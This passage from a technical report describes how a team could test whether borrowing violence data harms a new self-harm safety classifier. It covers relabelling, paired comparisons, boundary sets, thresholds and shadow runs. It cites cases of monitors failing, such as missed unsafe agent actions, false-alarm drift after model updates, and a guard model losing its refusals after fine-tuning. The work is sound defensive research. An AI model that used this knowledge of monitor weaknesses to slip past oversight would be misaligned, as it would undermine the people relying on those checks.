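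Li and colleagues tested the method on census data, on text datasets with noisy labels and on 25 language datasets. It predicted whether a new combination of sources would help or hurt with an F1 of about 0.8, far better than averaging their individual effects. On five small language tasks, training with the selected sources scored 5.5% higher on average than training on the target task alone and 5.4% higher than using all the sources. Usually only three or four of the 24 sources were worth keeping.

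The procedure needs up to eight training runs per source. For 20 candidates, that is up to 160 runs, compared with about a million to test every combination. For six candidates, the reduction is much smaller, from 64 runs to as many as 48. Using 40% of the data and a fifth of the training time cut the whole procedure from 38 hours to 3 on one dataset and from 31 to 4 on another, with little loss in accuracy.

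Adding up scores assumes that each source has the same effect regardless of what else is in the pool. Two hate-speech datasets might each help alone but add little together. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) replaces the sum with a model that can represent such interactions. The model's estimates of the effect of removing one task had a 25% higher correlation with the true effects than those of earlier methods.

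They also avoided most of the retraining. A pretrained model's output changes almost linearly near its starting parameters, so one can estimate the result of fine-tuning on any set of tasks by solving a regression on gradients. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses the same idea to estimate fine-tuning results in seconds for language models with billions of parameters. Almost any team would then have enough compute to use surrogates, but neither method's reported tests include harm categories.

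### Choosing fine-tuning data for language models

Siboni and Rostami (2026) report the most careful recent test of a surrogate in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They turned 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, critiques of methods and "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000-example mixtures of these types and tested them on a target type left out of training. The results are therefore not transfer gains as defined earlier.

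One bad source canceled most of the benefit of the others. On multi-hop questions, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 22% after training on all seven other types. Dropping critiques and two other types raised the score to 34%. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before running the test mixtures, and their errors were less than half those of a baseline that predicted no effect. A surrogate fitted to 24 runs achieved 96% of the gain from the full set.

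Choosing the sources most similar to the target worked less well than using the surrogate's choice, which scored 3 to 16 percentage points higher on the multi-hop and critique targets, though each comparison used a single training run. Some pairs of tasks also had opposite effects on each other. Definitions helped with multi-hop questions more than an average source did, while multi-hop questions made the model worse at definitions. Reversals this clear were rare, occurring in three of 28 pairs on one model and four on another.

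Unlike Standley and colleagues, Siboni and Rostami found that the effects were stable across models. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and 0.88 between two model families. This may be because they fine-tuned pretrained models and kept the amount of data fixed. If the result holds for safety classifiers, a team could do its test runs on a small model and apply the results to a large one. It would still need new test runs for different data, because the correlation with a second collection of texts was below 0.55.

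### Comparing abuse datasets

Very little of this work uses harm data. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) found only one study that had tried to measure how similar abuse datasets are. In that study, Fortuna and colleagues (2020) averaged the word embeddings of all the texts in each class and compared the averages. "Hate speech" in the Davidson tweets was far from the "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" classes of Waseem, another Twitter dataset, but fairly close to "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments.

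These distances matched how classifiers performed. Models trained on Davidson did badly on Waseem, and vice versa. Comparing class averages is therefore at least a better guide than comparing label names. It is also more informative than comparing whole datasets, because the labels determine which texts go into each average. But a class average reflects both the topic and the labeling rule, so a large distance might mean only that one dataset contains more tweets about women and the other more about immigrants.

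By 2021, attempts to predict results from other features of a dataset had led to contradictory advice. One group found that datasets with more abusive posts produced classifiers that worked better on other datasets. Another found that the best two datasets were among those with the least abuse, and credited their explicit language and less biased sampling. Each group compared only a handful of datasets, which differed in many ways at once, so neither could isolate a cause. Both also measured how well a classifier trained on one dataset works on another, which is different from the effect of adding the first dataset to the second.

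The later evidence is mixed. Martin and Roger got their best transfer from the training domain closest to the test domain, but HIPPO performed poorly on held-out datasets that used familiar words such as "targeted" in unfamiliar ways.

### When the most similar texts have the most disputed labels

Similarity scores computed only from texts can't distinguish datasets that contain the same texts with different labels. Suppose the self-harm team has annotators relabel all 20,000 graphic violence texts under the self-harm policy. Every text-similarity score would stay the same. But the original labels made the classifier in example A flag every graphic account of past self-injury, and the new labels would allow it to pass those accounts.

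Using similarity to filter the borrowed data could make matters worse. In an invented example, the violence dataset has 2,000 graphic accounts of past self-injury and 18,000 reports of wars and accidents. As before, the self-harm policy flags 10% of the accounts and the violence policy flags 70%. The team has 100 such accounts of its own and wants to borrow 1,000 texts with their existing labels.

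If it picks them at random, about 100 will be accounts of self-injury. The pooled rate for this group is then

$$\frac{10 + 70}{200} = 40\%,$$

and the classifier still passes them. If the team instead picks the 1,000 texts most similar to its own, they will probably all be accounts of self-injury. The pooled rate becomes

$$\frac{10 + 700}{1{,}100} \approx 65\%,$$

and the classifier flags every one. The war reports that the filter threw out carry labels that are just as wrong for this policy, but they do less damage because the monitor rarely receives anything like them.

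This argument applies to classifiers with a single output and no policy in the prompt. None of the studies cited here tested it on harm data. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect inside language models. Across 24 pairs of tasks, fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components recovered part of the loss. The experiment trained on one task at a time, so it measured forgetting rather than the effect of pooling data.

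A surrogate model could detect the problem because it uses the target loss after actual training, but only if the validation texts include enough accounts of self-injury. A check that takes less work is to have annotators apply the self-harm policy to the 50 borrowed texts most similar to the target data. In this example, about 35 would be labeled positive in the violence dataset, but only about 5 would be positive under the self-harm policy. If the two sets of labels had mostly agreed, the similarity would have been a good reason to borrow the data.

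## Testing for damage before a new monitor is deployed

The self-harm team can use six tests to check for damage from the violence data, listed roughly in order of the resources they require. Published work supports most of the individual tests, but none of the studies cited here tried the whole sequence. The sample sizes below come from applying standard statistical methods to invented numbers.

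### Relabelling a sample of the borrowed data

The team draws 200 of the 20,000 violence texts at random, and its annotators label them under the self-harm policy without seeing the original labels. Suppose 30 of the new labels differ from the labels the texts would carry in training. The disagreement rate is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

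so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%.

Some of those disagreements will be ordinary annotator error. The team can estimate how many by having the same annotators relabel 200 of its own texts. If they also contradict 12% of those labels, the two policies conflict on far fewer than 15% of the texts.

Relabelling has good published support and can change a large share of labels. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for companies, a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from violation to acceptable, though some of its changes may have been wrong. The self-harm team could do this cheaply by having a language model label all 20,000 texts and having people check a sample of those where its label differs from the original.

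A random sample will contain few of the texts that matter most. If 2,000 of the violence texts are graphic accounts of past self-injury, only about 20 will be in the sample, so the team should also label the borrowed texts most similar to its own. A sample can miss rarer violations entirely. If one borrowed text in 200 encourages self-harm, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance ($0.995^{200}$) of containing none. If the team finds none, the rate is probably below 1.5%, but that still allows up to 300 such texts in the full dataset, three times as many as the team has labelled itself. Before using the violence texts as negatives, the team should therefore run its target-only classifier on them and check the highest-scoring ones by hand.

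### Training the models to compare

The next test measures transfer gain directly. The team trains with the borrowed data at weights $\lambda$ of 0 (target-only), 0.1, 1 and 20, where 20 is equivalent to concatenating the two full datasets. It repeats this with 250, 500 and 1,000 target texts, using five random seeds for each combination, for 60 runs. The theory predicts that borrowing may help with 250 target texts and hurt with 1,000. If the gain shrinks as the target data grow, that suggests the team should drop the borrowed data later, even if they help now.

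The pooled model also sees 21 times as many texts as the target-only model, so it may improve just because it trains for longer or learns the answer format. To separate these effects from the effect of the violence data, the team can train a control that replaces the violence texts with 20,000 ordinary texts from its own traffic, all labelled as allowed, with class weights adjusted so that positives count for as much as in the pooled run. If positives are as rare as in OpenAI's traffic, only about eight of those labels would be wrong. If the control does as well as the pooled model, the violence data added nothing beyond these effects. This control is inferred from Antypas and Camacho-Collados's same-size mixtures, and it adds 15 runs.

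The team should tune the learning rate separately for each mixture, as Martin and Roger suggest. Comparisons between mixtures are also noisy. In their experiment, the 95% interval for AUROC on agent transcripts was about 0.04 wide, so they could not have reliably distinguished two mixtures whose AUROCs differed by 0.01.

Seeds add more noise. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two five-seed averages is uncertain by about 3 points. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built classifiers on Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers found high variance between seeds and took advantage of it by training many probes and keeping a good one. That's a sensible way to build a monitor, but it can bias a comparison between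 training methods. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run, or 3 points here, even if nothing has improved. Both training methods should get the same number of seeds, and the team should pick seeds and weights on validation data that it doesn't use for the final test.

### How many test texts the comparison needs

With 100 policy-breaking texts in the test set, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A result of 80% for one model and 85% for another is therefore only weak evidence that the second model catches more.

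A team can learn more by scoring the target-only and pooled models on the same texts and counting only the texts on which they disagree. Suppose the target-only model catches 80 of 100 harmful texts and the pooled model catches 90. If the pooled model catches the same 80 plus ten others, all ten disagreements favour it, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. If it catches 20 new texts but misses ten of the old ones, the probability is about 10%. Recall rises 10 points in both cases, but only the first result is convincing evidence of an improvement.

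False positives need far more texts because they should be rare. Suppose the team wants to tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each model gets its own independent sample, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

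harmless texts, or 4,600 altogether. With a paired test, both models score the same texts. Let $\psi$ be the share of texts that exactly one model flags and $d$ the difference between the two rates. The number of texts is then approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

| Overlap between the two models' false alarms | Flagged by exactly one model | Harmless texts needed |
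|---|---|---|
| The pooled model repeats all of the target-only model's false alarms | 1% | 780 |
| It repeats half of them | 2% | 1,570 |
| The false alarms are unrelated | 3% | 2,300 |

Two models trained partly on the same data will probably share many mistakes, so the real number is likely well under 2,300. But the paired test compares only two particular trained models, and the result could differ with other seeds, so the team should repeat it for several pairs of seeds.

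All of these figures assume independent texts, but ten messages from one conversation aren't independent. Gao (2026) adds in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators often handle false alarms by conversation or task, not by message. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations. The team should decide whether its reviewers will handle messages, conversations or tasks, and count in that unit.

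### Building a boundary set

An ordinary test set can hide overflow, so the team also needs a boundary set, made of texts close to the edge of the policy. For self-harm, it should include:

- graphic material that the policy allows, such as war reports and accounts of recovery from self-injury;
- texts that break a different policy, such as threats against another person;
- harmless lookalikes, such as "this deadline is killing me" or a question from a worried parent;
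- texts that do encourage self-harm, but calmly and without gore.

Without the last group, a classifier that flagged nothing would get a perfect score.

Language models can write much of the test data. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from real policy documents. It used one prompt to generate a text that breaks a given rule and another to generate a matching text on the same topic that complies. The test set in *Shieldstral* pairs a text that fits the target category with one that fits a neighbouring category, and asks the same question about both. A separate model checked each label. Different models generated the test set and the training data, which is worth copying because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising one model's writing style. The self-harm team should still have people check the labels, since language models are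 most likely to get the hardest cases wrong.

The groups need separate scores because their results can differ widely. Kramár and colleagues separated harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks from texts unrelated to cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used harmless chemistry questions from two exams to test classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the questions from one exam and 26% of those from the other, which is much harder. A combined rate would depend mostly on how many questions came from each exam.

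With 200 texts in a group, a false positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect serious overflow, like the rise from 15 to 85 flagged texts in this report's first example. The most important figure is the change in this rate from target-only to pooled training. If the classifier reads its policy from a prompt, the team should also score the same texts under a second policy that reverses some of the labels.

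### Holding out whole sources

Suppose the team's target texts come from two forums and its own app. The team trains both models without texts from the first forum, tests them on that forum, and then repeats this for the other two sources. If pooling helps only on sources that were in the training data, the pooled model has probably learned a source shortcut.

The case for this test is strong, since Fomin's probe did much worse on datasets left out of training. But he had no target-only baseline, so we are inferring that the method can detect negative transfer. The same source must be left out of both models' training data, because removing a source also removes useful examples. With only three sources, the results are better treated as warnings than as a statistical test.

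The team can also leave out parts of the borrowed data. If the 20,000 violence texts came from four datasets, four extra pooled runs, each omitting one dataset, could show that a single dataset causes most of the damage. If all the target texts come from one source, the best substitute for testing on a separate source may be to hold out the most recent month. This is a weaker test because the users and the writing style will be much the same.

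### Setting the threshold on target data

Pooled training can make a classifier stricter or more lenient without making it better or worse at ranking texts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that the mix of labels in the training data significantly changed how much potentially harmful content the model tolerated. If the team compares two models at a threshold of 0.5, it may mistake a change in strictness for a change in quality. It should choose a threshold for each model that gives the same false positive rate on harmless target texts, say 1%, and compare recall.

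Those harmless texts have to come from the traffic the monitor will run on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes on four language models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. At the probes' default threshold, the false positive rate was at most 3% on ordinary instructions, compared with the 29% to 42% already mentioned for harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These were simple probes trained on 450 prompts, and a fine-tuned classifier may do better, but the team shouldn't assume so. If 5% of the harmless traffic sounds harmful, and the monitor flags 35% of that and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is 2.7%, and almost two thirds of the false alarms come from that 5%.

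The texts used to set a monitor's threshold can't also be used to test it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold on a tenth of the harmless data and evaluates the monitor on the rest. It also redraws the split 500 times to measure how much setting the threshold on the test data inflates the monitors' results.

Gao calculates the smallest number of harmless examples that can support a limit on false alarms. If the team sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless examples will score above it is at most $0.95^m$, which first falls below 5% at $m = 59$. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299. However, a threshold that high may miss most violations. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents exposed to malicious instructions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the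 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

Having enough examples doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. Two of Gao's other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but their false alarm rates on the test tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%.

### Retesting old policies and running without enforcement

If the self-harm policy is added to a classifier that already enforces other policies, the new data can also make the classifier worse at enforcing those. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single models on five groups of harms in sequence, and the models became worse at identifying specific harm categories. RouteGuard held up better because it froze its existing specialists, added a new one, and retrained only the router on a fifth of the data from all groups. The loss can also be small. Adding generated data to *Shieldstral* lowered its F1 on an existing safety benchmark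 from 88.5 to 87.1, and merging models brought it back to 88.0.

Kang and colleagues found much larger changes between versions of Meta's Llama Guard. From version 2 to version 4, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on social media messages but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on violations of the EU's data protection law. The versions differ in many ways, so new training data may not be the cause, but a team that upgraded based only on the social media result would have missed the drop on data protection.

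In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts it refused fell from 85% to zero. This is the most dramatic result, but it is harder to interpret because the test used only 20 harmful prompts and looked for keywords in the answers. After fine-tuning, none of the answers was a refusal or a harmful reply, so the model may have forgotten the answer format rather than the difference between safe and unsafe. Either failure would break a monitor, and a test of the new policy alone could miss both.

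The team should keep a test set for every existing policy and run a paired test on each. With ten policies and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so a stricter level, such as 0.5% per policy, makes sense.

Classifiers that read another model's activations also need a new threshold check whenever that model changes. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and then updated the underlying language model (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026). The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, reaching 15.12% in the worst case. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006 in those cases, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed the increase. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine cases from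 the first half of the study.

After these tests, the team can run the monitor on live traffic and record what it flags without acting on the flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for a month with a classifier system that guards against dangerous requests, and that the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. This figure is an upper limit on the harmless requests the system would have blocked, rather than a false positive rate, because some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous.

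Such a run can also expose errors that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated boilerplate. On the first day of its run without enforcement, the system raised a false alarm over star ratings, which repeat for legitimate reasons. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the system raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

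The self-harm team would get the most from running the target-only and pooled models side by side. Its reviewers need to label only the texts that one model flags and the other passes, because the rest don't affect the difference between them. If the models disagree on 1% of 10,000 texts, that means 100 labels. Measuring how many violations a monitor misses takes far more labelling. If 0.04% of texts encourage self-harm and the monitor misses a fifth of them, reviewers would have to read about 12,500 passed texts to find one miss, so the team still has to estimate recall from the labelled test set.

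### When there are too few target examples to test

A team with only 20 policy-breaking texts can't do most of this. If its classifier catches 16 of them, the true recall could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The best solution is to label more texts. OpenAI's method of selecting texts for labelling found self-harm in 1.85% of the texts it chose. At that rate, finding 100 positives would take about 5,400 labels, or 90 hours at one minute each. But a sample chosen partly by a classifier overrepresents the violations that classifiers find easily, so it tends to overstate recall.

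If that's too slow, the team can rehearse on a policy it already knows well. Suppose the company has 10,000 texts labelled for harassment. The team hides all but 200 of the labels, 20 of them positive, and borrows hate-speech data the same way it plans to borrow violence data for self-harm. It trains both models and uses the hidden labels to measure the transfer gain accurately. It repeats this with other random sets of 200, because small samples vary a lot. If pooling helps in nearly every draw at a weight of 0.1 and hurts at 1, then 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for self-harm.

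None of the studies cited here checked whether a rehearsal predicts the result for a new policy. The closest published work is by Mo and colleagues, who treated harms they had already labelled as if they arrived one at a time, but measured damage to old categories.

A rehearsal on one pair of harms may well mislead the team about another. Labels for harassment and hate speech may agree on most of the texts they share, while labels for self-harm and graphic violence conflict on the texts that matter. Siboni and Rostami's measured effects carried over well between models but much less well to a second collection of texts, which suggests they may not carry over well to a different pair of harms. The team can reduce this problem by rehearsing with a pair of policies whose relabelling results resemble those of the intended pair, with about the same disagreement rate in the same kind of borderline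 text.

Hiding labels from an established category also doesn't reproduce the conditions of a new policy. The 200 remaining harassment labels come from annotators who have had years to settle the borderline cases, so they will contain fewer mistakes than the first 200 self-harm labels. The base model has probably also seen plenty of public writing about harassment. Target-only training may therefore do better in the rehearsal than it would on a less familiar harm, which would make borrowing look less useful than it is.

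Rehearsing on several policies helps a little, but if pooling hurt half of all policies, all three rehearsals in a set of three would still show a gain one time in eight. Until the team has enough real test texts, it would be safer to send the monitor's flags to human reviewers than to let it remove anything automatically.

### Deciding what to do with the borrowed data

Suppose most of the 30 disagreements are graphic accounts of past self-injury. Relabelling all 2,000 such accounts would take about 33 hours at one minute each, and the team could keep the other 18,000 texts as negatives at a low weight. It would then rerun the comparison, since the relabelled data are in effect a new dataset.

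If the company has to enforce both policies, keeping them separate may be better than relabelling. *Protect* has a separate small adapter for each of its four safety categories. A single model can also keep policies separate, as Roblox's does. Nandwana and colleagues argue that this helps the model adapt to new policies.

The table below is inference from the theory and experiments in this report, and nobody has tested it as a procedure.

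| Decision | Test results that favour it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Few labels conflict. Pooling helps across seeds and on held-out sources, with no extra false alarms on the boundary set. | Repeat the comparison when the number of target labels has doubled. |
| Reweight | Pooling hurts at a weight of 1 or 20 but helps at 0.1. | Choose the weight on validation data and confirm it on fresh texts. |
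| Relabel | Conflicts are concentrated in a group of texts that annotators can pick out. | Relabel that group first, then train again. |
| Separate | The policies give different labels to the same texts, and the company needs both. | Give each policy its own head, prompt or adapter, and check for overflow. |
| Discard | Pooling hurts at every weight even after relabelling and separation, or does no better than the control with ordinary texts. | Keep some of the texts, correctly labelled, for the boundary set. |
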